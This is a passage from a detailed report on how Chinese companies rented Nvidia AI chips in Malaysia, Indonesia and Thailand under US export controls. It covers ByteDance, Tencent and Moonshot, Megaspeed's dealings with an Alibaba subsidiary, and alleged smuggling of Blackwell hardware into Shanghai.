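Tom's Hardware reports that lawyers nevertheless considered the arrangement completely legal. Their view reflected the rules of the time. Aivres was an American company, and Inspur's minority stake did not put it on the Entity List. Indosat was not Chinese, and INF Tech received only computing power. The narrow exception for weapons and military intelligence did not seem to apply, because INF Tech's stated business was civilian.

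Critics worried less about INF Tech than about blacklisted companies using the same route. The law has since changed. The new rule applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s, based on the threshold Morrison Foerster gives. INF Tech's cluster, at about 5,800 H100-equivalents, is more than seven times that size. A seller who knew about such a customer would now need a licence, and would need one anyway to ship the chips to Indosat.

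The INF Tech case did not involve diversion, but Indonesia features in at least one alleged diversion case. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged executives in connection with 130 AI servers that allegedly went to China through Japan and Indonesia, according to OECD's *Nvidia and Supermicro Executives Charged in AI Chip Smuggling Scheme to China* (2026).

### What Thailand approved

Thailand's Board of Investment offers tax breaks and other incentives to projects it approves. In 2025 it approved 746 billion baht (about $23 billion) of planned data centres, or 40% of all the investment it approved that year, according to *Data Center Investments under Thailand’s Updated Incentive Criteria* (2026), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and TikTok have all committed money to Thai data centres or cloud services.

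The largest approval came on 6 May 2026, when the Thailand Board of Investment cleared six projects worth 958 billion baht, or about $29 billion, as announced in its *Thailand Approves $29 Billion Investment Wave as Data Center Demand Surges*. Chinese-owned TikTok's expansion accounted for 842 billion baht of this, according to The Next Web's *Thailand approves $29bn in projects* (2026), which is 88% of the total.

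Khaosod English's *TikTok to invest over $26 billion in Thailand data infrastructure expansion* (2026) describes the other two data centres:

- Skyline, part of the DAMAC group of the United Arab Emirates, is to spend $1.46 billion on a site in Chachoengsao province with a planned 200 MW of IT power.
- Bridge Data Centres, which also operates in Johor, is to spend $769 million on a site in Chonburi province.

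Skyline's project costs about $7 million per megawatt, which suggests that the total covers the building and its power and cooling but not AI servers. TikTok's investment is for more servers, so the two sums are not comparable. The size of TikTok's investment also does not show how many advanced US chips it will have in Thailand. As a subsidiary of a Chinese company, TikTok has needed a licence to buy them since 2023. It could spend the money on ordinary servers to store and deliver videos, or on chips that the US rules do not cover.

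BOI approvals are also a poor guide to which data centres are operating. By September 2026, government agencies had counted 35 operating data centres in Thailand, only 11 of which had received BOI support, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (2026). The other 24, mostly in industrial estates, had opened with permits from other agencies.

### Power in the eastern zone and the pause

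Chachoengsao and Chonburi are two of the three provinces in the Eastern Economic Corridor, a special industrial zone south-east of Bangkok. Chula Sukmanop, who heads the zone's office, thinks large investors can rely on the existing energy system for two or three years. After that they will need more clean energy, and Chula expects at least 100 billion baht of spending on clean power and recycled water to follow the data centres. The Nation Thailand's *Thailand tackles data centre loopholes amid divided views* (2026) also includes a warning from former commerce minister Narongchai Akrasanee that investors could go elsewhere if Thailand hesitated. Critics doubt that data centres are the best use of the country's power, water and public support.

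The Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026) reported in August that government officials were preparing zoning rules to spread out data-centre projects clustered in the eastern zone and reduce competition for electricity and water.

On 4 September a new policy board paused 49 projects under construction and 117 that were waiting for permits. Developers had been applying separately to electricity utilities, water authorities and building regulators, and no agency could see a project's total needs. Some data centres had registered as warehouses. The BOI had stopped its own approvals earlier. The Nation Thailand dates that halt to April, which conflicts with the approvals of 6 May unless the BOI exempted projects already under review.

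Thailand, like Malaysia, had a problem with speculative applications. The finance minister, Ekniti Nitithanprapas, said that some applicants had obtained power reservations or building permits to resell them, according to kamon (2026) on the news site ThaiPublica. A committee will recheck 57 projects and remove those whose developers do not intend to invest.

The cabinet approved new rules on 10 November, about two months after the pause began. They divide data centres into seven classes by power demand. Sites above 20 MW must be in industrial areas, while those between 0.5 and 20 MW can also be in commercial areas if they follow a code of practice on matters such as noise, heat and energy efficiency. The government still has to consult on the details. Projects already approved can continue, and the proposal before the cabinet also allowed those that had applied before 11 August to go ahead,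 according to Bangkokbiznews.

The bigger change is for new large projects, which will have to compete on what they offer the Thai economy, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand plans competitive selection for new data centres* (2026). This resembles Singapore's system, though Thailand has not announced a limit on total capacity. Developers without an approval will probably now take longer to start in Thailand than they would have a year ago.

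### OBON and Siam AI

US investigators suspect a Thai company of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people over servers made by Super Micro, identifying a South-East Asian buyer in the indictment only as "Company-1". People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok company that bought $2.5 billion of servers, and that some of the servers had allegedly gone to Alibaba (The Star, *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026).

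US authorities have not charged OBON or publicly accused it of wrongdoing. Bloomberg could not reach OBON for comment. The company's listed phone number no longer worked, nobody answered an email, and staff at its office building turned a reporter away. Alibaba denied any involvement and said that it had no business relationship with OBON or Super Micro and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

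The identification rests on anonymous sources, but import records give it some support. OBON's imports of AI servers fell steeply around the time Super Micro paused shipments to Company-1 in October 2024. They rose sharply in April and May 2025, when, prosecutors allege, more than $500 million of servers went to China. The records cannot show whether OBON's servers later left Thailand.

The suspicion also affects Thailand's national AI plans. In 2024 OBON announced it would launch Siam AI, which became Nvidia's first official cloud partner in the country. Siam AI's chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, had also run OBON. He told Bloomberg that he left OBON when he started Siam AI, and that the new company was not involved. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Thailands SiamAI denies exporting US AI servers to China*, Siam AI said it "has not engaged in the export of AI servers to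 China". One person familiar with Siam AI's operations said OBON was among its suppliers.

The United States planned or considered chip controls on Thailand three times before imposing them in the rule of November 2026. BIS said it added Thailand and the other four countries because of the risk of diversion.

### How the two compare with Johor

Johor's main advantage is its size, and its main disadvantage is that almost all its space is taken. Knight Frank's vacancy figures, reported by TechRepublic, cover colocation space that operators have already built.

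| | Johor | Indonesia | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live capacity | 1,110 MW | 72 MW at Oracle's Batam site; 110 MW at four other operators | 35 operating data centres; total MW uncertain |
| Vacancy | 0.7% | 20.5% in Jakarta | 23.3% in Bangkok |
| Large projects not yet live | 1,200 MW planned by YTL, partly built | 360 MW planned by Firmus; up to 650 MW planned by BDx | 200 MW approved for Skyline |
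| Rules for new projects | State committee; restrictions on water-intensive cooling | No single office for approvals | Competitive selection planned; over 20 MW only in industrial areas |
| Advanced US chips | Licence required, with an exclusion for US companies | Same | Same |

The four other Indonesian operators are the three KPMG examples above and IndoKeppel, which has 5 MW. This list omits some large companies, so Indonesia's total is higher. Thailand's total is hard to establish because some data centres are registered as other kinds of business. Bangkok's sites are small. Six data centres have applied to open there, each needing 9 to 23 MW, and three are running.

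Malaysia's low average tariff probably gives it an advantage on electricity prices. But averages are only a rough guide to what a data centre pays, because big customers elsewhere may negotiate their own terms.

### Room for tenants from Malaysia

If many tenants left Johor, Jakarta and Bangkok would not have enough vacant data-centre space for them. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the share of South-East Asian data-centre capacity with links to China at 32% to 63%. The wide range presumably reflects different definitions of a link. If even the lower figure held for Johor, about 355 MW of its live capacity would have such links. To have that much space vacant, Jakarta and Bangkok would need about 1,600 MW of colocation capacity between them, nearly one and a half times Johor's live total. Much of their vacant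 space is also probably unsuitable for AI racks, which need far more power and cooling than ordinary servers.

Moving from Johor to Jakarta or Bangkok would not help Chinese companies much in getting advanced US chips, even if there were enough space, because they would face the same licence requirement. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) says Nvidia has reportedly stopped AI server shipments to all four countries while it works out how to comply. Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026) also reports that Nvidia told its suppliers to halt shipments immediately.

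An industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to face the least disruption in Thailand, while Thai operators will have to spend more on checking their customers and may wait longer for chips. The same should be true in Indonesia, where Oracle already has a large site. An American company delayed by Johor's crowded grid can build on Batam or in eastern Thailand and still import its chips without a licence, provided it meets the conditions and does not exceed the threshold for serving Chinese customers.

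Both countries could also host ordinary cloud services, which do not need controlled chips. The Thai industry source expects these services to continue normally and thinks Chinese cloud companies may turn to Chinese-made AI chips. Those companies might then choose sites for their space, power and local users. That could favour Jakarta and Bangkok for serving Indonesian and Thai customers, but it would not replace the training clusters that Chinese companies came to Malaysia to rent.

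Thailand's central bank expects that, under certain conditions, the US rule will have a limited effect on the country, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026). That is plausible for the economy as a whole, since much of the approved investment has yet to be spent. The risk is greater for individual projects. The industry source expects some Thai data centres to face delays or redesign, especially those that depend on Chinese technology companies as customers.

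## ByteDance and other Chinese tenants

ByteDance is the best documented of the Chinese companies that rent US chips in Southeast Asia. It leases data-centre space from some companies and computing power from others. Its main known landlord in Johor is Bridge Data Centres. DCD's *TikTok owner ByteDance to expand Malaysia data center footprint* describes ByteDance as the main tenant of Bridge's MY06 campus at Sedenak Tech Park. In 2024 Malaysia's then trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said ByteDance would spend another RM1.5 billion ($317 million) on its data centres.

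### ByteDance's chips

Oracle has supplied ByteDance with computing power, but it is unclear how much of it is in Malaysia. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian neocloud in the top tier of Nvidia's cloud partners, has leased servers with H100 chips to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the two companies were planning a much larger cluster. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) describes it as about 500 Blackwell systems with roughly 36,000 chips. That is 72 chips per system, the same as in the racks INF Tech used in Indonesia. At 2.5 H100s per chip, the cluster would have about 90,000 H100-equivalents, or 15% of Epoch AI's estimate for DayOne's Nusajaya campus. It would need about 60 MW of IT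 power.

The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026) puts the cost at more than $2.5 billion if the plan goes through, or about $69,000 per chip. Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip for INF Tech's cluster. The higher figure may include more networking and storage equipment. It is unclear how many of the new chips arrived before Nvidia reportedly stopped shipments to Malaysia in November 2026. Any not delivered by then now need a US licence.

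There is no reliable total for ByteDance's capacity in the region. TikTok's expansion in Thailand and the Singapore award shared with AirTrunk were announced without chip counts, and the tenant at Nusajaya is unknown.

ByteDance needs computing power in Southeast Asia to recommend TikTok videos, run chatbots for users outside China, and train the models behind those chatbots. TikTok has to choose the next video within a fraction of a second, so it helps to have servers near users. Much of this recommendation work can run on chips that the US rules do not cover. ByteDance planned to use the Aolani cluster for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing global demand, according to Awesome Capital's *ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026). It has not said how much of the cluster would go to each purpose.

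The choice of Blackwell chips suggests that the most demanding work was a large part of the plan. The Decoder reports that in January 2026 China approved imports of more than 400,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips for companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. The United States still barred Blackwell chips from China, so ByteDance could legally use them only abroad.

### Training data in suitcases

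*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report by Huang and Lin (2025), gives the most detailed account of a Chinese company training a model in Malaysia. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives contained 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer, which the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. AI servers at the time usually held eight chips, so the company probably rented about 2,400 chips.

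That is enough to train a capable model. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, said it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips similar to the H100.

The engineers flew because they thought sending the data over the internet could take months. At a steady 100 megabits a second, 80 terabytes takes 74 days. At ten times that speed it takes about a week, so the engineers must have expected a slow or unreliable connection out of China. A flight takes a few hours, plus the time to copy the data on and off the drives.

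Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives a much larger total of 4.8 petabytes, because it treats the 80 terabytes as the amount on each drive. That is very unlikely, since the largest hard drives on sale in 2025 held less than half that much. A total of 80 terabytes across 60 drives would be about 1.3 terabytes each, which is an ordinary amount.

Before the trip, the company spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because major changes would be difficult once the data had left China. The engineers later returned with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Even a 100-megabit-per-second connection could have carried those results in about a day, so getting the finished model back to China was much easier than moving the training data out.

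The company also took steps to avoid attention. It had first rented from the same data centre in July 2024 through a Singapore subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking more strictly who was using their chips, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead, so it registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The engineers had carried their drives in one piece of luggage on an earlier trip, but this time they divided them among four suitcases so that Malaysian customs would be less suspicious.

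None of this shows that the rental broke US law, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had warned US companies to take steps to stop customers from using US chips to train Chinese models. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the newspaper's account, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

### Tencent, Moonshot and Z.AI

Other large Chinese developers rent abroad, and not only in Southeast Asia. The British neocloud Nscale has about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). The newspaper's sources said Tencent would use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. That is more than two and a half times the number in INF Tech's cluster.

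Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, a source told Reuters (*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). Alibaba's planned overseas spending was higher.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, wanted to rent at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe, according to a CNBC report cited in Dobler's *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* adds that the company mainly wanted capacity to serve users, though it also asked about clusters for training. Moonshot expects to release models less often if it loses its overseas computing.

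Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, appears to depend on rented chips for training. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company had hoped to finish training its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026. A person familiar with the matter said the new US restrictions could delay the launch until 2027. The model was already late, partly because US companies had made it harder to train on their models' answers.

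Only a few of these deals come with a chip count. The H100-equivalents below use the same conversion as for INF Tech's cluster.

| Tenant | Supplier and place | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | About 90,000 | Planned in March 2026 |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | More than 2,000 B200s | More than 5,000 | Rented |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | At least 15,000 | Reported deal; not confirmed as live |
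| Unnamed developer | Data centre in Malaysia | About 300 servers | About 2,400, if each held eight H100s | In use in 2025 |
| Moonshot | Neoclouds in Europe | At least 8,000 Blackwell chips | At least 20,000 | Sought in 2026 |

### What a tenant can do from China

Once its data is in place, a tenant can do almost everything remotely. To train a model, engineers in China send their program to the cluster, start the run and monitor its progress. The cluster regularly saves copies of the unfinished model so that the engineers can restart from one if something fails.

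Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, is easier still. It usually needs far less data than the original training, so a company can normally send everything over the internet. To serve users, the company runs a copy of the model on the rented servers. A chatbot takes seconds to write a reply, so the network delay between China and Southeast Asia makes little difference.

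Chinese law may restrict the data a company can send abroad. A company needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it exports what the law calls "important data" or personal information about more than a million people. The limit is lower for sensitive information such as medical records. The rules also cover data carried out of the country on hard drives. They are less of a problem for data collected abroad, such as the data ByteDance collects from TikTok's foreign users.

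Renting is also expensive. One hour on a B300 cost $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 about four weeks later, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. At the lower price, Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia would cost about $380 million a year, although large customers usually get a discount for a long contract. A tenant using one chip around the clock at $7.19 would spend $69,000, the cost per chip in the Aolani plan, in about 13 months. That comparison leaves out electricity and the building, but it shows why a company with steady work would want a long contract at a lower rate.

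Tenants also risk losing access altogether. A week before the US rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected Washington to restrict remote use (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, AsiaOne, 2026). According to Reuters, a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in capacity, and smaller AI developers were considering approaching large rental companies in Southeast Asia.

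### What the contracts say

Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, according to Noah Tan, but shorter deals and transfers also occur. Huang and Lin report that in early 2025 a Beijing technology firm took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had set aside for an American cloud company.

The supplier usually finds its customers before it buys the chips. Indosat did this with INF Tech. Huang and Lin describe a fund that leases out AI servers, which signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, had put $5 million into the fund. He said its backers had urged him to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

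This order makes sense because lenders want to see a source of income before they pay for chips. Customers may also provide some of the money. CoreWeave, a large US neocloud, said in its 2025 prospectus that customers typically pay 15% to 25% of a long contract's value in advance. They owe the rest whether or not they use the machines. Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia may have similar terms, but their contracts are generally private.

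A single tenant can account for most of a supplier's income. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nscale earned 73% of its 2025 revenue from Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance that rented the chips in Norway. Mustaffa's former project manager described a similar dependence in Southeast Asia, where operators might sign up for large amounts of electricity and reserve half for Chinese clients.

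Such dependence also worries lenders. After the US rule took effect, a company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients asked to extend its loans, and its lenders delayed a decision, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). If a tenant can no longer legally use the chips, the contract determines whether it still has to pay. A supplier that cannot collect the rent may still owe its lenders for the hardware.

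The supplier has to know how many chips a tenant wants, for how long and which company will pay, but not what the tenant will compute. The name on the contract may reveal little about who the tenant is. Nscale's filing for a US stock-market listing did not mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. In the hard-drive case, the Malaysian data centre clearly knew that its customer was Chinese, since it had suggested the local entity. Nvidia and its vendors were less likely to have been told.

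### A legal trade and the purpose of the controls

Tenants and suppliers have a strong argument that their arrangements were legal before November 2026. An Nvidia spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the export rules allowed such clouds outside China "by design". Aolani said that it followed all the rules and that its customers did not own the chips or have any claim to them. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) calls the arrangement a loophole but agrees that US law did not forbid it at the time.

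Chen Jingwei, a data-centre specialist quoted by Yicai Global, says Chinese internet companies built in Southeast Asia to serve strong local demand from online shopping as well as to get around the chip ban. Nvidia argues that US security benefits if the world's cloud services run on American hardware rather than a foreign competitor's. Renting also leaves Washington with some control, because a supplier can shut off a customer's account but cannot recall chips already in China.

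Critics reply that the controls were meant to slow China's development of advanced AI, and that a company can train a model on chips it doesn't own. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told Huang and Lin that Chinese remote access was "something we were consistently concerned about". In 2024 the US government acted on a similar concern by telling G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, if it wanted to keep its access to Nvidia chips.

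The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market mainly because they need computing power to compete with the United States in training models.

The critics' case is strongest for training, because the finished model can go back to China even though the chips stay in Malaysia. It is weaker for a data centre used to recommend videos to TikTok users in Bangkok. Even then, renting abroad may help a company's work in China by freeing chips there that would otherwise serve foreign users.

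Chinese companies' reactions also suggest that rented chips mattered to their progress. The day before the new US rule took effect, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said, "It sets everyone back in China."

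## Megaspeed and Alibaba

Megaspeed International, a neocloud based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025. Its largest known customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Internal records that Reuters described in December 2026 suggest that Megaspeed bought servers to match Alibaba's orders, but they do not show any hardware reaching China.

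### From a games company to Nvidia's largest regional customer

Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese games company. According to Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, it registered in Singapore as 7Road International in September 2015. In March 2023 it took its present name, and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is another name for Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who was Megaspeed's managing director from March to November 2023.

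That November a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became Megaspeed's sole owner. In the same month BIS began requiring licences for chip sales to any company, wherever it was based, whose ultimate parent was Chinese. No public record connects the two events, but a Chinese ultimate parent would have made Megaspeed's later purchases subject to that requirement. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata, and his whereabouts are unclear. A reporter who visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found an interior design firm there.

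Alice Huang stayed involved after 2023. US officials describe her as Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, and the company says she left that August. She became widely known in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with her. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, but China calls the suspicion groundless. Reuters could not verify her alleged links to the Chinese government.

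Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation, according to a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). "Creation" presumably means the relaunch of March 2023, since the company was by then more than seven years old. Four days is little time to establish who owns a customer and where its money comes from, though Nvidia may have begun its checks earlier.

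Liang reports that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates. Megaspeed's accounts for 2024 list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. The most important here is Speedmatrix, in Malaysia, which placed some of the group's largest server orders.

### Alibaba's deposits

Apex registered in Singapore in July 2023 at a building that Alibaba and its shopping business Lazada lease. In May 2026 the US short-seller Culper Research alleged that Alibaba might have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's Nvidia chips. Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, so it stood to gain if investors believed the allegation.

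The records that Reuters later reviewed give the allegation some support. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reports that they cover 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth US$13.3 billion in total. One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems. Another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, though Reuters' companion list, in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), describes this sum as a refundable deposit too. Both entries date from March 2025 and amend an agreement that runs until March 2028.

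Both sums work out to about $3.45 million per system. Indosat paid about $3.1 million for each of the 72-chip racks that INF Tech used in Indonesia, so a "system" here is probably also a 72-chip rack. In that case, the 615 systems would hold about 44,000 chips, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. That is more than the cluster ByteDance planned with Aolani. Both entries amend the same agreement, so the 440 systems may be additional to the 615 or overlap with them.

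At that price, Apex's deposit would have covered roughly the full cost of the machines. Neocloud customers often pay part of a long contract in advance, so a large deposit is not suspicious in itself. But this one would have left Megaspeed with little need to spend its own money or borrow from a bank.

It is unclear how much Apex paid. Reuters had earlier put Apex's prepayments to Megaspeed and other suppliers for capacity in the region at about $4.2 billion. The two March entries would account for $3.64 billion of this if they were separate and Apex paid both in full. Another entry records a $50 million refund to Apex.

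### Matching Apex's orders to Megaspeed's purchases

One set of entries shows how an order from Alibaba could become a purchase of Nvidia hardware:

1. Apex agreed to take another 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity from Megaspeed by 28 February 2026, in a supplementary agreement listed at $1.1 billion. A petaflop is a million billion operations a second.
2. In July 2025 Speedmatrix recorded an $804 million order for 249 racks of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips. The seller was Aivres, the Californian server maker that also built INF Tech's racks. Speedmatrix recorded another $136 million for components.
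3. Megaspeed would install such racks in rented data-centre space and supply their computing power to the customer over a network.

Reuters lists the first two entries separately, but their numbers match exactly. A GB300 rack performs 180 petaflops at the 16-bit precision commonly used for training, so 249 racks provide 44,820 petaflops. Speedmatrix was therefore almost certainly buying those racks for Apex.

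In another matching pair of entries, Apex had a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips from Aivres for $547 million.

These matches also show why the $13.3 billion total overstates the size of the business. It counts the same machines once when Megaspeed buys them and again when Apex contracts to use them, and it includes loans, amendments and transfers between Megaspeed's own companies. The $4.6 billion of imports better indicates how much hardware Megaspeed obtained.

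The largest Aivres orders total about $2.5 billion. The chip counts below assume 72 chips per rack and eight per server, figures consistent with the prices.

| Speedmatrix's orders from Aivres | Recorded price | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 racks, with extra components | $940 million | About 17,900 | About 45,000 |
| 3,450 H100 servers, in two orders | $843 million | About 27,600 | About 27,600 |
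| 3,066 H200 servers, in two orders | About $746 million | About 24,500 | About 24,500 |

If Aivres delivered everything, Speedmatrix would have received about 97,000 H100-equivalents from this one supplier. But none of the purchases Reuters describes is large enough to provide Apex's 615 Blackwell racks. Megaspeed may have bought those racks from another company or never received them.

Megaspeed's Thai unit also agreed to buy $22 million of components for 85 racks of GB200 servers, which it planned to install in Bangkok in April 2025. The Singapore company signed for 166 units with H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China under the 2022 export controls. After late 2023, Nvidia needed a licence to sell the H800 to China, so Megaspeed may simply have bought unsold stock.

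Reuters could not establish which transactions the companies completed, who used the computing power, or whether anyone obtained any US licences the deals required. The records do not show whether Chinese companies logged in remotely. Apex is the customer in the contracts, but it could have passed the capacity to Alibaba's engineers in China, to Lazada, or to cloud customers elsewhere.

### Whether Apex was a tenant or a buyer

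Under the rules before November 2026, Apex could generally rent advanced chips in Malaysia without a US licence but needed one to buy them. Much therefore depends on whether Megaspeed bought the chips for itself or on Alibaba's behalf.

Corporate filings show that Apex had more than an ordinary tenant's interest in the equipment. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that, in an agreement dated 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged specified IT and network equipment to Apex, along with intellectual property and related rights. Apex would have a claim on those assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The agreement was still active on 11 November 2026. Aolani, by contrast, has defended its rentals to ByteDance partly by saying that its customers have no claim to the chips.

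The pledge could have an innocent explanation, since a customer that pays a large deposit to a young company will want security in case the company fails, as a bank would. Holding security is also different from owning the equipment, and Apex would probably have needed a US licence to take possession of any controlled chips. The filings do not establish that the pledged equipment included the Blackwell racks, which Speedmatrix ordered a year later.

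Still, the deposits, the matching orders and the pledge suggest that Alibaba's subsidiary carried much of the financial risk of chips it could not have bought itself. Whether that made it the legal buyer is a question for US investigators, who are also examining Megaspeed's ownership. If they found that Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, Apex's role would matter less, because Megaspeed would have needed licences whoever its customers were.

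### The landlords and YTL's denial

Megaspeed rented its data-centre space from several companies. The records include leases worth $122 million with Bridge Data Centres, $66 million with GDS and $53 million with Brightray Science. A proposed $781 million deal with Computility Technology was for a 100 MW facility to be delivered in two phases during 2026.

The largest lease is with a YTL company, YTL DC South. An entry from May 2025 lists it at $897 million for 96 MW over seven years, with a required $300 million bank guarantee. That would power about 800 Blackwell racks at about 120 kilowatts each, more than all those in Apex's $2.12 billion deposit. The 96 MW is also almost a third of the 300 MW that YTL described as under construction or nearly ready in October 2025. The entry does not show how much of the leased capacity ever went live.

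The lease is relevant to the New York Times' report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre. YTL denies such reports, and YTL Power said after the story that it complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

The lease and the denial may both be accurate. If the lease took effect, YTL had a business relationship with the Megaspeed group, but as a colocation landlord it would not necessarily have known who used the chips. Even if the newspaper's account is correct, it describes remote access, which is not evidence of diversion.

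DayOne is moving to end its contract with Speedmatrix, which leased 18 MW, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). This contract may be the GDS lease in the records, because DayOne was formerly GDS's international arm. DayOne began contacting its lenders on 24 November, just after the United States blacklisted Speedmatrix. It hopes to list its shares in the United States, so it has a strong reason to avoid a blacklisted tenant.

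### Blackwell hardware in Shanghai

The best public evidence of restricted chips in China related to this case comes from loan documents. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) republishes Bloomberg's report on two companies with equipment at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed.

Shanghai Shuoyao offered hardware there as collateral for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan. A serial number in the filings identified a GB300 rack. Another company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Shanghai Kezhan has a parent company in Tokyo, and it borrowed the money from a leasing company owned by a local government agency.

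These chips have always needed a US licence to enter China. Jensen Huang once claimed that such machines were too big to smuggle, since a full GB300 rack weighs more than 1,500 kilograms. If the filings are correct and nobody had an undisclosed licence, someone smuggled such machines into China.

The number of racks is uncertain. Speedmatrix's GB300 racks cost less than $4 million each, even with the extra components, so a $14 million loan suggests that Shuoyao either pledged more than one rack or borrowed against a much higher Chinese price. 中财网's *英伟达Blackwell芯片现身上海关联数据中心* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, adds that the site had H200 chips and that some equipment had changed hands several times.

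The documents do not establish that Megaspeed supplied any of it. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the GB300 rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, whereas the large orders in Megaspeed's records went to Aivres. Megaspeed could have bought from Gigabyte as well, but no published document traces the rack from a Megaspeed data centre to Shanghai. Shuoyao describes its ties with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Nvidia said its transactions complied with the laws in force at the time.

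### The US investigation

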